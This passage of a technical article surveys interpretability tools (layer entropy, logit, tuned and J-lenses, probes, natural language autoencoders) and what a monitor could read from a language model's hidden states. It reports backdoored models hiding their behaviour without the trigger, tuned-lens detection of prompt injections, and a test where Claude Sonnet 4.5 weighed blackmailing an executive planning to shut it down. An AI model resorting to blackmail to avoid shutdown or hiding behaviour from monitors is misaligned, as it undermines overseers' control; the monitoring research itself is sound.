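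With short labels, however, the ratio can exceed 1. If every text in a sample ended in "lock", the current token would never vary, so the hidden state would carry no information about it. The hidden state could still carry information from earlier words about the next token. Some of the four-token estimates appear to cross the limit. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, but short labels could have the same effect even with unlimited data.

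"Optimally compressed" therefore means only that when researchers look just at the directions of hidden states, at a resolution of 100 reference directions, and average over layers, they find almost as much information about the next few tokens as about the previous few. It does not mean that the model has erased everything else.

The estimator could not detect most of the information in a prompt. With 100 reference directions, the estimated entropy of a layer is at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, while identifying a freely chosen token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. A falling estimate of I(X;Z) means that, at this resolution, the directions of the hidden states depend less on the recent tokens. This can happen even in an injective model, where every prompt has its own state. Conklin and colleagues present their estimates as useful for comparing models, not as the true entropy of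 the hidden states. Using 50 reference directions changed the values but not the overall pattern.

Compression in this sense is weak evidence about what a monitor can read. The estimator uses random directions, while a linear probe is trained to find a direction that predicts its label. A small difference along that direction may barely change the estimate but still be enough for the probe to predict the label.

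### Which layers compress most

An average across layers can hide large differences between them. Layers with entropies of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same average as three layers with 0.7. Studies of individual layers often use matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the hidden states of a text's tokens spread over different directions. One version starts with the matrix of dot products between these states. Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the part of the states' total squared length that lies along one of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the matrix entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, the exponential of this entropy is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. It is 100 for 100 states of equal length at right angles to one another, and 1 if all the states lie along one line.

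In most of these studies, entropy is lowest somewhere between the first layers and the later ones:

- *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply after the first layer and then rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it is also high, then low, then high again, with a peak at layer 28.
- *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) found that normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer. A model with narrower middle layers avoided this collapse.
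- *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also describes compression followed by re-expansion, and uses the layer with the lowest effective rank to locate the bottleneck.

Researchers agree less about whether low entropy is useful. *Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that intermediate layers often provide good features for other tasks because they balance compression against preserving information. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same fall and rise in entropy, but the hidden states separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise again.

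A single token may cause much of the drop. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that entropy fell when the first token's hidden state became extremely long in the middle layers. The paper also proves that such a long state lowers the entropy. Suppose one of 100 equally long states at right angles grows to 100 times its length. Its share of the total squared length rises from 1% to about 99%, and the effective rank falls from 100 to about 1.1. The other 99 states have not changed, so a probe that reads any of them receives the same numbers as before.

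The result also depends on which vectors the researchers measure. *KV-CoRE* (2026) studied keys and values, the vectors that attention computes from hidden states and stores for later tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank of these vectors was often highest in the middle layers, while those in early and late layers were easier to compress. This may be because the model normalises each hidden state before computing its key and value, which prevents a single state with a very large norm from dominating.

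Matrix entropy is a poor guide to which layer a monitor should read. Rep2Text worked best at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, although entropy in the model's chat version peaks near layer 27.

### Real bottlenecks in image networks

Many image networks have layers that must discard information about their input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to each patch of an image or of an earlier layer's output. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the layer's input patches from its output. They scored the decoder by the share of the patches' variance it recovered.

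In seven of the networks, the share for filters larger than a single position started close to 1.0 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the last layer. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 between the last two layers.

Recovery ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 across four ResNet50 layers that all reduce 1,152 numbers to 128. Patches often vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, so Spiridonov and colleagues compared the number of directions that explain 98% of the variance with the layer's number of outputs. This comparison explained recovery better than depth did. Layers with at least as many outputs as directions allowed almost complete recovery at any depth. ReLU also removes some information. In nearly every layer, filters trained for reconstruction retained more than the network's own filters, so width was not the only limit.

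These scores are lower bounds, because more powerful decoders recovered more from the narrow layers. Each score also describes only one layer. ResNets have connections that carry information around some layers and add it back afterwards, so what one layer discards may still reach the next. A transformer's residual stream does the same and usually keeps the same width throughout.

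## What the logit lens and tuned lens show at each layer

Matrix entropy summarizes a layer in one number, which doesn't show what the layer's hidden states are about. A lens converts an intermediate hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model stopped at that layer, and the highest-scoring tokens often make sense. If "lock" scores highest, the hidden state probably contains something to do with locks. However, a word missing from the top of the list is often still represented in the hidden state.

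### The logit lens

Let h be the hidden state after some layer, and u the sum of everything the later layers add to it. The model's final logits are then W · norm(h + u), where norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix, with one learned vector per token. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed leaving out u:

logit lens(h) = W · norm(h).

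Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and we ignore normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "lock", (0, 1) for "door" and (−1, −1) for "her". The state (2, 1) gives these tokens scores of 2, 1 and −3, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

The model's output would not change if the layer stored the same state rotated by a quarter turn, as (−1, 2), and the next layer rotated it back before doing anything else. But the lens would then give "door" 91% and "lock" 5%. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model that rotated its states in this way would keep all its information while making the readout meaningless. This mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2, possibly because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big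 ones.

### Why the input token disappears

nostalgebraist applied the lens to a 48-layer version of GPT-2 as it read part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved gradually. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" before the model settled on a comma (the actual next word was "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually already near the top of the list.

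GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the logit lens gives the input token a probability close to 1. In later readouts, the input token almost never appeared. After one layer, the readout was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another). nostalgebraist initially concluded that the model does not "keep the inputs around".

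A later addition to the post weakened this conclusion. The input token had often dropped only to a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still high in a vocabulary of 50,257. In another test, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", although the word reached the top of the readout only in the last layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the word. SipIt's exact recovery of prompts from GPT-2 Small is stronger evidence that the wording survives.

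A token can vanish from the readout without any loss of information. In the three-token example, suppose each token's embedding equals its unembedding vector, and the first layer reverses the sign of every entry. The state for "lock" changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which gives "lock" the lowest score of the three. The same happens to "door" and "her", so the lens ranks every input token last. But the three states still differ, so a probe could identify each token perfectly. Lowering the current token's score can also help a real model predict the next token, because a word rarely follows itself.

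### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked much less well on some later models than on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout made no sense before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, unlike in GPT-2.

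A lens's readout could be biased even if it looks plausible. If a lens reflects the model's developing prediction, each token's average probability over a large body of text should be about the same at every layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

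Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The later layers' contributions may not average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the result. The directions in which hidden states vary also change gradually from layer to layer, so the unembedding matrix may not fit earlier states. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b).

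In the rotated example, the right A turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), and "lock" returns to the top.

To find A and b, the researchers kept the model fixed and minimised the KL divergence between its final next-token probabilities and those from the lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The resulting lenses had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested. They also still worked after moderate changes to the model. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

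### What a readout leaves out

A lens's full list of token scores usually determines the normalised hidden state, just as enough next-token probabilities determine the final one. But people read only the top five or ten tokens, or the scores of a few expected answers, so they miss anything in the hidden state that affects only the other tokens' scores.

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's next-token probabilities, so training does not push other information into its top tokens. Belrose and colleagues chose this objective because a lens trained on the correct next tokens could learn things that the model had not. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether it is legal to pick her lock. A perfect tuned lens would show "yes" and "no" at the end of the prompt. The training does not push it to show "her", even if the hidden state records whose lock it is.

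A lens can be a good basis for a monitor when the label is closely related to the prediction. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. Some classifiers used summaries of the logit-lens readout, such as its entropy and the rank of the chosen token at each layer, while others used the raw hidden state at the first token of the answer. Across six models, accuracy was 73% to 78% with the lens summaries and 68% to 79% with the raw states from the best layer. The lens summaries did better on the three Llama models, and the raw states did better on Gemma and the two Qwen models.

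This comparison somewhat favours the lens, because its summaries covered all layers and positions, while the raw state came from a single layer and position. The classifiers were also random forests, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules and may be poor at finding a pattern spread over thousands of entries. Still, a model's uncertainty directly affects its next-token probabilities, so a lens should do well on this task, whereas a user's intent to cause harm may have no such effect.

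### Lenses from 2026

The logit lens and tuned lens are still common tools, but newer methods aim to show more than the next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. It is based on how small changes to an intermediate hidden state affect the model's final hidden states, both at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these effects for one prompt. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer:

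J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

If J is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the J-lens has a matrix for each layer, but its matrix measures how a small change in the layer's state affects the output, while the tuned lens is trained to match the output. Suppose a model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer might represent "heart" before later layers arrive at "four". Because "heart" reliably leads to "four" in such questions, a tuned lens can match the output better by translating the state for "heart" straight into "four". Gurnee and colleagues found that tuned lenses tend to skip to the answer in this way. The J-lens can show the intermediate step because, over ordinary text, a small push towards "heart" mostly makes the model more likely to write "heart".

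In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" was the top J-lens token across a range of layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of the copied sentence. J-lens readouts were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. They were noisy in roughly the first third, where the researchers could not tell whether the hidden states lacked such content or the lens failed to show it.

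Even in the middle layers, a model can use information that does not appear in the J-lens readout. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of roughly equal length, it started new lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the line's length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts across eleven passages. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered correctly. Replacing the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but had no effect on where it broke lines in the continuation task.

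The J-lens also accounts for only a small part of a hidden state. About 25 token directions were active at a time, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three lenses are also limited to reading out single tokens. If a tokeniser splits "photoperiodism" into several pieces, a readout of "photo" could refer to many other words. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by describing hidden states in whole sentences.

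The J++-lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), refines the J-lens to reduce noise. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using weights chosen to reveal known intermediate steps, such as "heart" in the question above. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. When they applied it to the difference between the original model's weights and the backdoored model's, it ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

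It worked less reliably on differences in activations. Some of the models had also learned to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. For these models, the usual comparison of activations on ordinary text largely missed the backdoor, and neither the J-lens nor the J++-lens revealed it, because the backdoor left almost no trace in those activations.

### What remains in the logits

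In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how much information is lost between a model's hidden states and its final answer. They showed images to three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B) and asked for one-word answers to questions of the form "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Some images were computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs.

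For each question, the researchers trained probes on the model's computations just before its first output token. Each probe used one of three inputs: the hidden state from the best layer, the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer (the trajectory), or a fixed set of the highest final logits. The table gives the range across the three models for linear probes. The first four columns show accuracy, averaged with equal weight on each possible answer, and the last shows the average error in the estimated number of other objects.

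| What the probe read | Shape of the object asked about | Its colour | Its position | Person in a photograph | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 1.00 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.28–0.37 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory for "yes" and "no" | 0.93–1.00 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.69–0.75 | 1.13–1.32 |
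| Top 2 final logits | 0.34–0.37 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| Top 66 to 82 final logits | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.73–0.84 | 1.17–1.27 |
| Several hundred final logits | 1.00 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.84–0.88 |

The question always named the object's shape and sometimes its colour, but it never gave the object's position or asked how many other objects there were. The results for people come only from questions about something else. The hidden states contained information about all of these. Probes for the colour, size, shape and material of background objects scored between 0.56 and 0.87, where guessing gives 0.50. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy as near the ceiling for almost every attribute, which is too generous for these objects.

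Almost all of this information is missing from the two highest logits, those for "yes" and "no", but it is still in the final layer's output. Probes given several hundred logits did nearly as well as probes given the hidden state, even on facts unrelated to the question. Probes predicted attributes of the target object better when the question mentioned them, but could predict the other attributes accurately from only half as many logits as the model has layers, or about 16 to 20.

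The 66 to 82 logits in the table match the size of the trajectory, which has two scores per layer. At this size, the final logits were about as informative as the trajectory, and more informative about colour. Replacing the linear probe on the trajectory with a small neural network raised accuracy at detecting people from 0.69–0.75 to 0.90–0.93, so the trajectory contained information that the linear probe had missed.

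The results for individual layers are the clearest evidence that a lens can omit information contained in a hidden state. Probes on hidden states did best at an intermediate layer, whereas probes on the tuned-lens logits of a single layer did best at the final layer and almost always did much worse at intermediate ones. Part of the loss may be because the lenses were trained only on text, not images.

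Blurring or otherwise corrupting an image often changed the answer from "yes" to "no", and the paper reports that probes could accurately predict this noise from the top two logits. But on the computer-generated scenes, the error in estimating the noise level fell only from 1.00 to about 0.78. Probes identified which of the three types of noise was present with an accuracy of 0.37 to 0.51, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

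Access through an ordinary API reveals much less than full access, but enough to do better than guessing. The researchers simulated a service that shows only the 20 highest logits for each reply. In the best version of this test, accuracy was 0.36 to 0.56 for colour and 0.58 to 0.62 for the presence of a person.

### Correct counts behind wrong answers

A model's output can also hide information that the question does ask for. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why language models miscount letters. They gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models gave all three answers about equally often.

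Linear probes, trained separately for each letter and tested on words left out of training, did much better. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens gave the correct count more than 90% of the time in the early layers. Accuracy was still above 80% at the end of the word, but fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The correct count was readable in earlier layers even when the model answered wrongly.

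The researchers then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The gap widened most in the last layers, which they attribute to a few components that suppress the correct answer, mainly the final MLP and, in Qwen, the attention heads of the final layer. The last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, but only about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Chat versions and larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

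The evidence that the information is present is stronger than the evidence that it is suppressed. Suppose an early readout gives the wrong answer a probability of 2% and the correct one 1%, and the final output gives them 50% and 20%. The gap has grown from 1 to 30 percentage points, but the correct answer has also become twenty times as likely. But the researchers found other signs of suppression. In one test, they ran Qwen on an altered prompt and replaced the output of one final-layer attention head with its output from the original prompt, which made the original prompt's correct answer less likely.

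The paper's conclusion that the models had worked out the answer is also uncertain. A probe trained to count the letter "p" is already specific to that letter, but the model has to get the letter from the prompt and combine it with the word's spelling. The hidden states may therefore contain the spelling in a readable form without containing the answer. In either case, someone who saw only the model's output would underestimate what its earlier layers contain.

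### Reading early, middle or late layers

Early layers are the best place for a monitor to read the details of individual tokens, such as their spelling. But attention has had few chances by then to bring in context, such as whose lock the user wants to open. Lens readouts are also least reliable in early layers, so a monitor would need a trained probe there.

Middle layers combine information from the whole prompt and can represent concepts that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which an AI assistant finds emails that it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. "Leverage" and a fragment of "blackmail" appeared in the J-lens while the model was still processing the emails. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model had identified the scenario as artificial. A monitor that read only the answer would have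 missed all of this. But the unembedding matrix often decodes middle layers poorly, so a developer has to fit a lens or train a probe for each one.

Late layers are the easiest to read with a lens, and the logit lens needs no training. But the next token dominates late readouts. If the model is about to begin a polite answer with "Sure", a late readout may show little else. This problem affects trained probes much less. In the Apple study, probes on the last layer's hidden states were typically about as accurate as those on the best layer.

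A monitor can also use the readouts from all layers together. Belrose and colleagues used changes in tuned-lens predictions across layers to detect prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), often with near-perfect accuracy. An attack may change the intermediate predictions even if the final answer looks normal. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour a model has practised thoroughly might become as automatic as breaking lines at the right column, in which case the J-lens might not show it at all.

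## Information that is present but hard to read

When a probe or lens does not find a fact in a hidden state, either the state lacks the fact or the tool cannot extract it. Mutual information does not reflect how hard extraction is, because it measures what could be learned with unlimited computing power. Developers also need a measure of what the tools they can build could extract.

### What a limited reader can extract

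*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* defines such a measure, called V-information, where V is a chosen family of readers, such as all logistic regressions. Each reader turns a hidden state X into probabilities for the possible values of a label Y. Its cost is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct value. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average cost that readers in V can reach, and H_V(Y) the lowest they can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

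I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible reader, this equals the mutual information.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. This is the XOR function, which the linear probe could not compute in the lock example. The state determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit.

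A logistic regression predicts the label with probability 1/(1 + e^−(va + wb + c)). If v, w and c are all zero, every prediction is 0.5 and the average loss is 1 bit. The errors then cancel out because one of the two states with a = 1 has the label 1 and the other has 0, and the same is true for b. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero, and since the loss is a convex function of the weights, no other weights can do better. The best logistic regression does no better than guessing without the state, so the usable information is 0 bits.

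The best linear threshold is still right in three of the four cases. For example, flagging every state in which a + b exceeds 0.5 is wrong only for (1, 1). Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the log loss used to fit a logistic regression penalizes confident mistakes more. If the regression gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) higher probabilities than (0, 0), it must give (1, 1) an even higher one, and the added loss from that mistake cancels the gain. A linear threshold can therefore reach 75% accuracy even when a logistic regression can extract no usable information.

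A later layer can make the label easier to read by adding a third number, the product ab. The label equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in the three numbers, so a logistic regression with large enough weights can extract almost the full bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after this step. Similarly, a deeper layer of a language model can be easier to read than an earlier one without containing any new information about the prompt.

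Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. A long prompt and its last-token state seem to be related in a similar way, since one run of the model produces the state but no known method reliably recovers the prompt from it.

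### As much information as the sentence itself

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used injectivity to question what probes can reveal. They studied BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, which they called a mild assumption because there are far more possible vectors than sentences.

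Let S be a sentence, R the vectors BERT computes from it, and T some property of the sentence, such as whether "love" is a noun in it. By the data-processing inequality, R cannot contain more information about T than S does. If no two sentences have the same vectors, S is also a function of R, so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and R and S contain the same amount of information about T. This is true for any property, however well BERT has been trained.

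The injectivity theorem supports the same argument for decoder-only models, but only for the last-token state or the full hidden matrix, because states at earlier positions do not depend on the whole prompt.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. That bound is the entropy of T minus the probe's average loss. On this view, a probe that finds grammar in a representation is no different from one that learns grammar itself. But since the sentence already contains the same information, they also doubted that probing for such properties is well grounded, and asked for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

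"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes measuring how much more information a representation has than a simpler version of itself. If the simpler version keeps only the identity of each word, the difference, called the gain, shows how much context helps. In "love is blind", for example, the context shows that "love" is a noun. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than the simpler version in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did so in all of them, but by at most 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, but its estimate can be if the probe on BERT's vectors is further from optimal than the probe on the words.

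### Do failed probes show that information is missing?

Nikolaou and colleagues remark that missing information does not explain a probe's failure. This follows from the same argument and, ignoring rounding, is correct in principle for any fact that the prompt determines, if the probe reads a state that depends on the whole prompt.

However, the guarantee applies to a reader with no limits, such as a table that lists the hidden state of every possible prompt with the right label. That table would be far too large to build, even for short prompts. A probe trained on a few thousand examples has to find a pattern that also holds for new prompts. In the XOR case, the state is guaranteed to contain the whole bit, but a logistic regression extracts none of it, even with unlimited training data.

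A failed probe shows that one type of probe, with the training data it had, could not extract the fact from one layer and position. The fact may still be present in the representation, but for a developer who can only use that type of probe, the practical result is the same as if it were missing.

The theorem is still a good reason to try another type of probe before concluding that information is missing. In the Apple study of vision-language models, for example, a small neural network detected people in photographs much more accurately than a linear probe did from the same tuned-lens scores. If the network had failed too, the researchers could not have told whether the information was missing or just harder to extract.

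### When the reader computes the answer itself

A successful readout is harder to interpret when the reader is more powerful, because the reader may have computed the answer itself. Suppose a prompt contains "17 × 23" and the model never multiplies the numbers. A powerful reader could recover both numbers from the hidden states, multiply them and output 391. Someone might then wrongly conclude that the model had computed the product.

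Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the same problem can affect tests that intervene on a network to check whether it implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first computes an intermediate value, such as whether two words match. An "alignment map" converts the network's hidden state into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold this value. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into a hidden state and let the network finish. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the trial counts as a success. The success rate is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

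If the alignment map can be any reversible function, almost any network passes. One of the main assumptions in the proof is injectivity, which means that every input has its own hidden state. A sufficiently complex map can then identify which input produced a state, compute the algorithm's intermediate value for that input and write it into the chosen coordinates. The proof also assumes, roughly, that for every possible output, some hidden state makes the remaining layers produce it. The inverse map can then select a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

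Nonlinear alignment maps can match an algorithm to a language model that cannot do the task the algorithm solves. One such task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do it. They also succeeded with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do it either. On a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, interchange-intervention accuracy was over 80% for randomly initialised networks.

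Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it may miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be, but they found that language models needed less complex maps for a perfect score as training progressed. So even when a perfect score is uninformative, we can learn something about the model from how complex the map had to be.

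### Controls for probes

Control tasks test for memorisation. In the version Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, every word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still be computing the answer itself. For example, a small neural network could easily learn XOR but be unable to memorise thousands of random labels.

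Another common control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network is normally injective too, so a powerful probe can recover the input from it and compute the fact itself. If the probe does better on the trained network, training has made the fact easier to read, but this control cannot show whether the network uses it. Spiridonov and colleagues used this baseline on image networks and found that the effect of training on how much of a layer's input they could recover depended on the architecture. The direction of the effect stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when they replaced their linear decoder with the widest one they tried.

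Causal tests can provide evidence that a model uses information it represents. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers suspected that the model represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This makes it unlikely that the representation of Texas was an unused by-product. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, so their meaning depends partly on how good the substitute is. The results of Sutter and colleagues add the condition that the method for finding what to replace must be simple enough to fail on a random network.

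### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder translates a hidden state into English and then tries to rebuild the state from the English alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. It uses an entire language model to read the hidden state, which makes it both powerful and difficult to check.

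The translator, or verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, and replace the embedding of one placeholder token in the prompt with the hidden state, scaled to a suitable length. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, usually about 500 tokens in total. A second copy of the model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the hidden state. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its state at the final token into an estimate of the original hidden state.

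If h is the original state and ĥ the estimate, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean state).

If always guessing the mean state gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor is trained by regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, because its output is words and the reconstruction error cannot pass back through them as a gradient. It generates several descriptions of the same state, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

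This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to list the features a language model would use to predict the next words. This stage gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The final autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

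The verbaliser could also have learned a private code that only the reconstructor understands. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Useful descriptions with false details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model answered questions about the original text using only the autoencoder's description. Another split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text.

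| Model | Correct answers about the text | Correct choice among ten continuations | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The descriptions are useful even though most of their claims have no support in the text. In one example from an autoencoder for Qwen, the source gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart. The description contained three wrong names, but it was right that the passage was about somebody's real name. The share of unsupported claims may overstate the number of errors, because a correct statement about what the model expects next might also have no support in the text so far.

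The training objective does little to penalize such errors, because a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty may still lead to nearly the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. They advise users to trust general themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions.

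They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues used the same method to train autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A better reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee a more accurate description. The score is still the main criterion users apply, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

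The score can also fail to reward correct information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which a hidden state points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" halves the number of possibilities, which is worth 1 bit. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The reconstructor must output a single vector of length one, and its lowest average squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for providing it.

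To address this, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, a version in which the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from the hidden state. If the reconstructor receives a noisy vector somewhere between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps it remove the noise. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that after the first 100 of 500 training steps, the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written and which method a model might have used on a maths problem, even though reconstruction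 continued to improve.

### The model's processing or the prompt?

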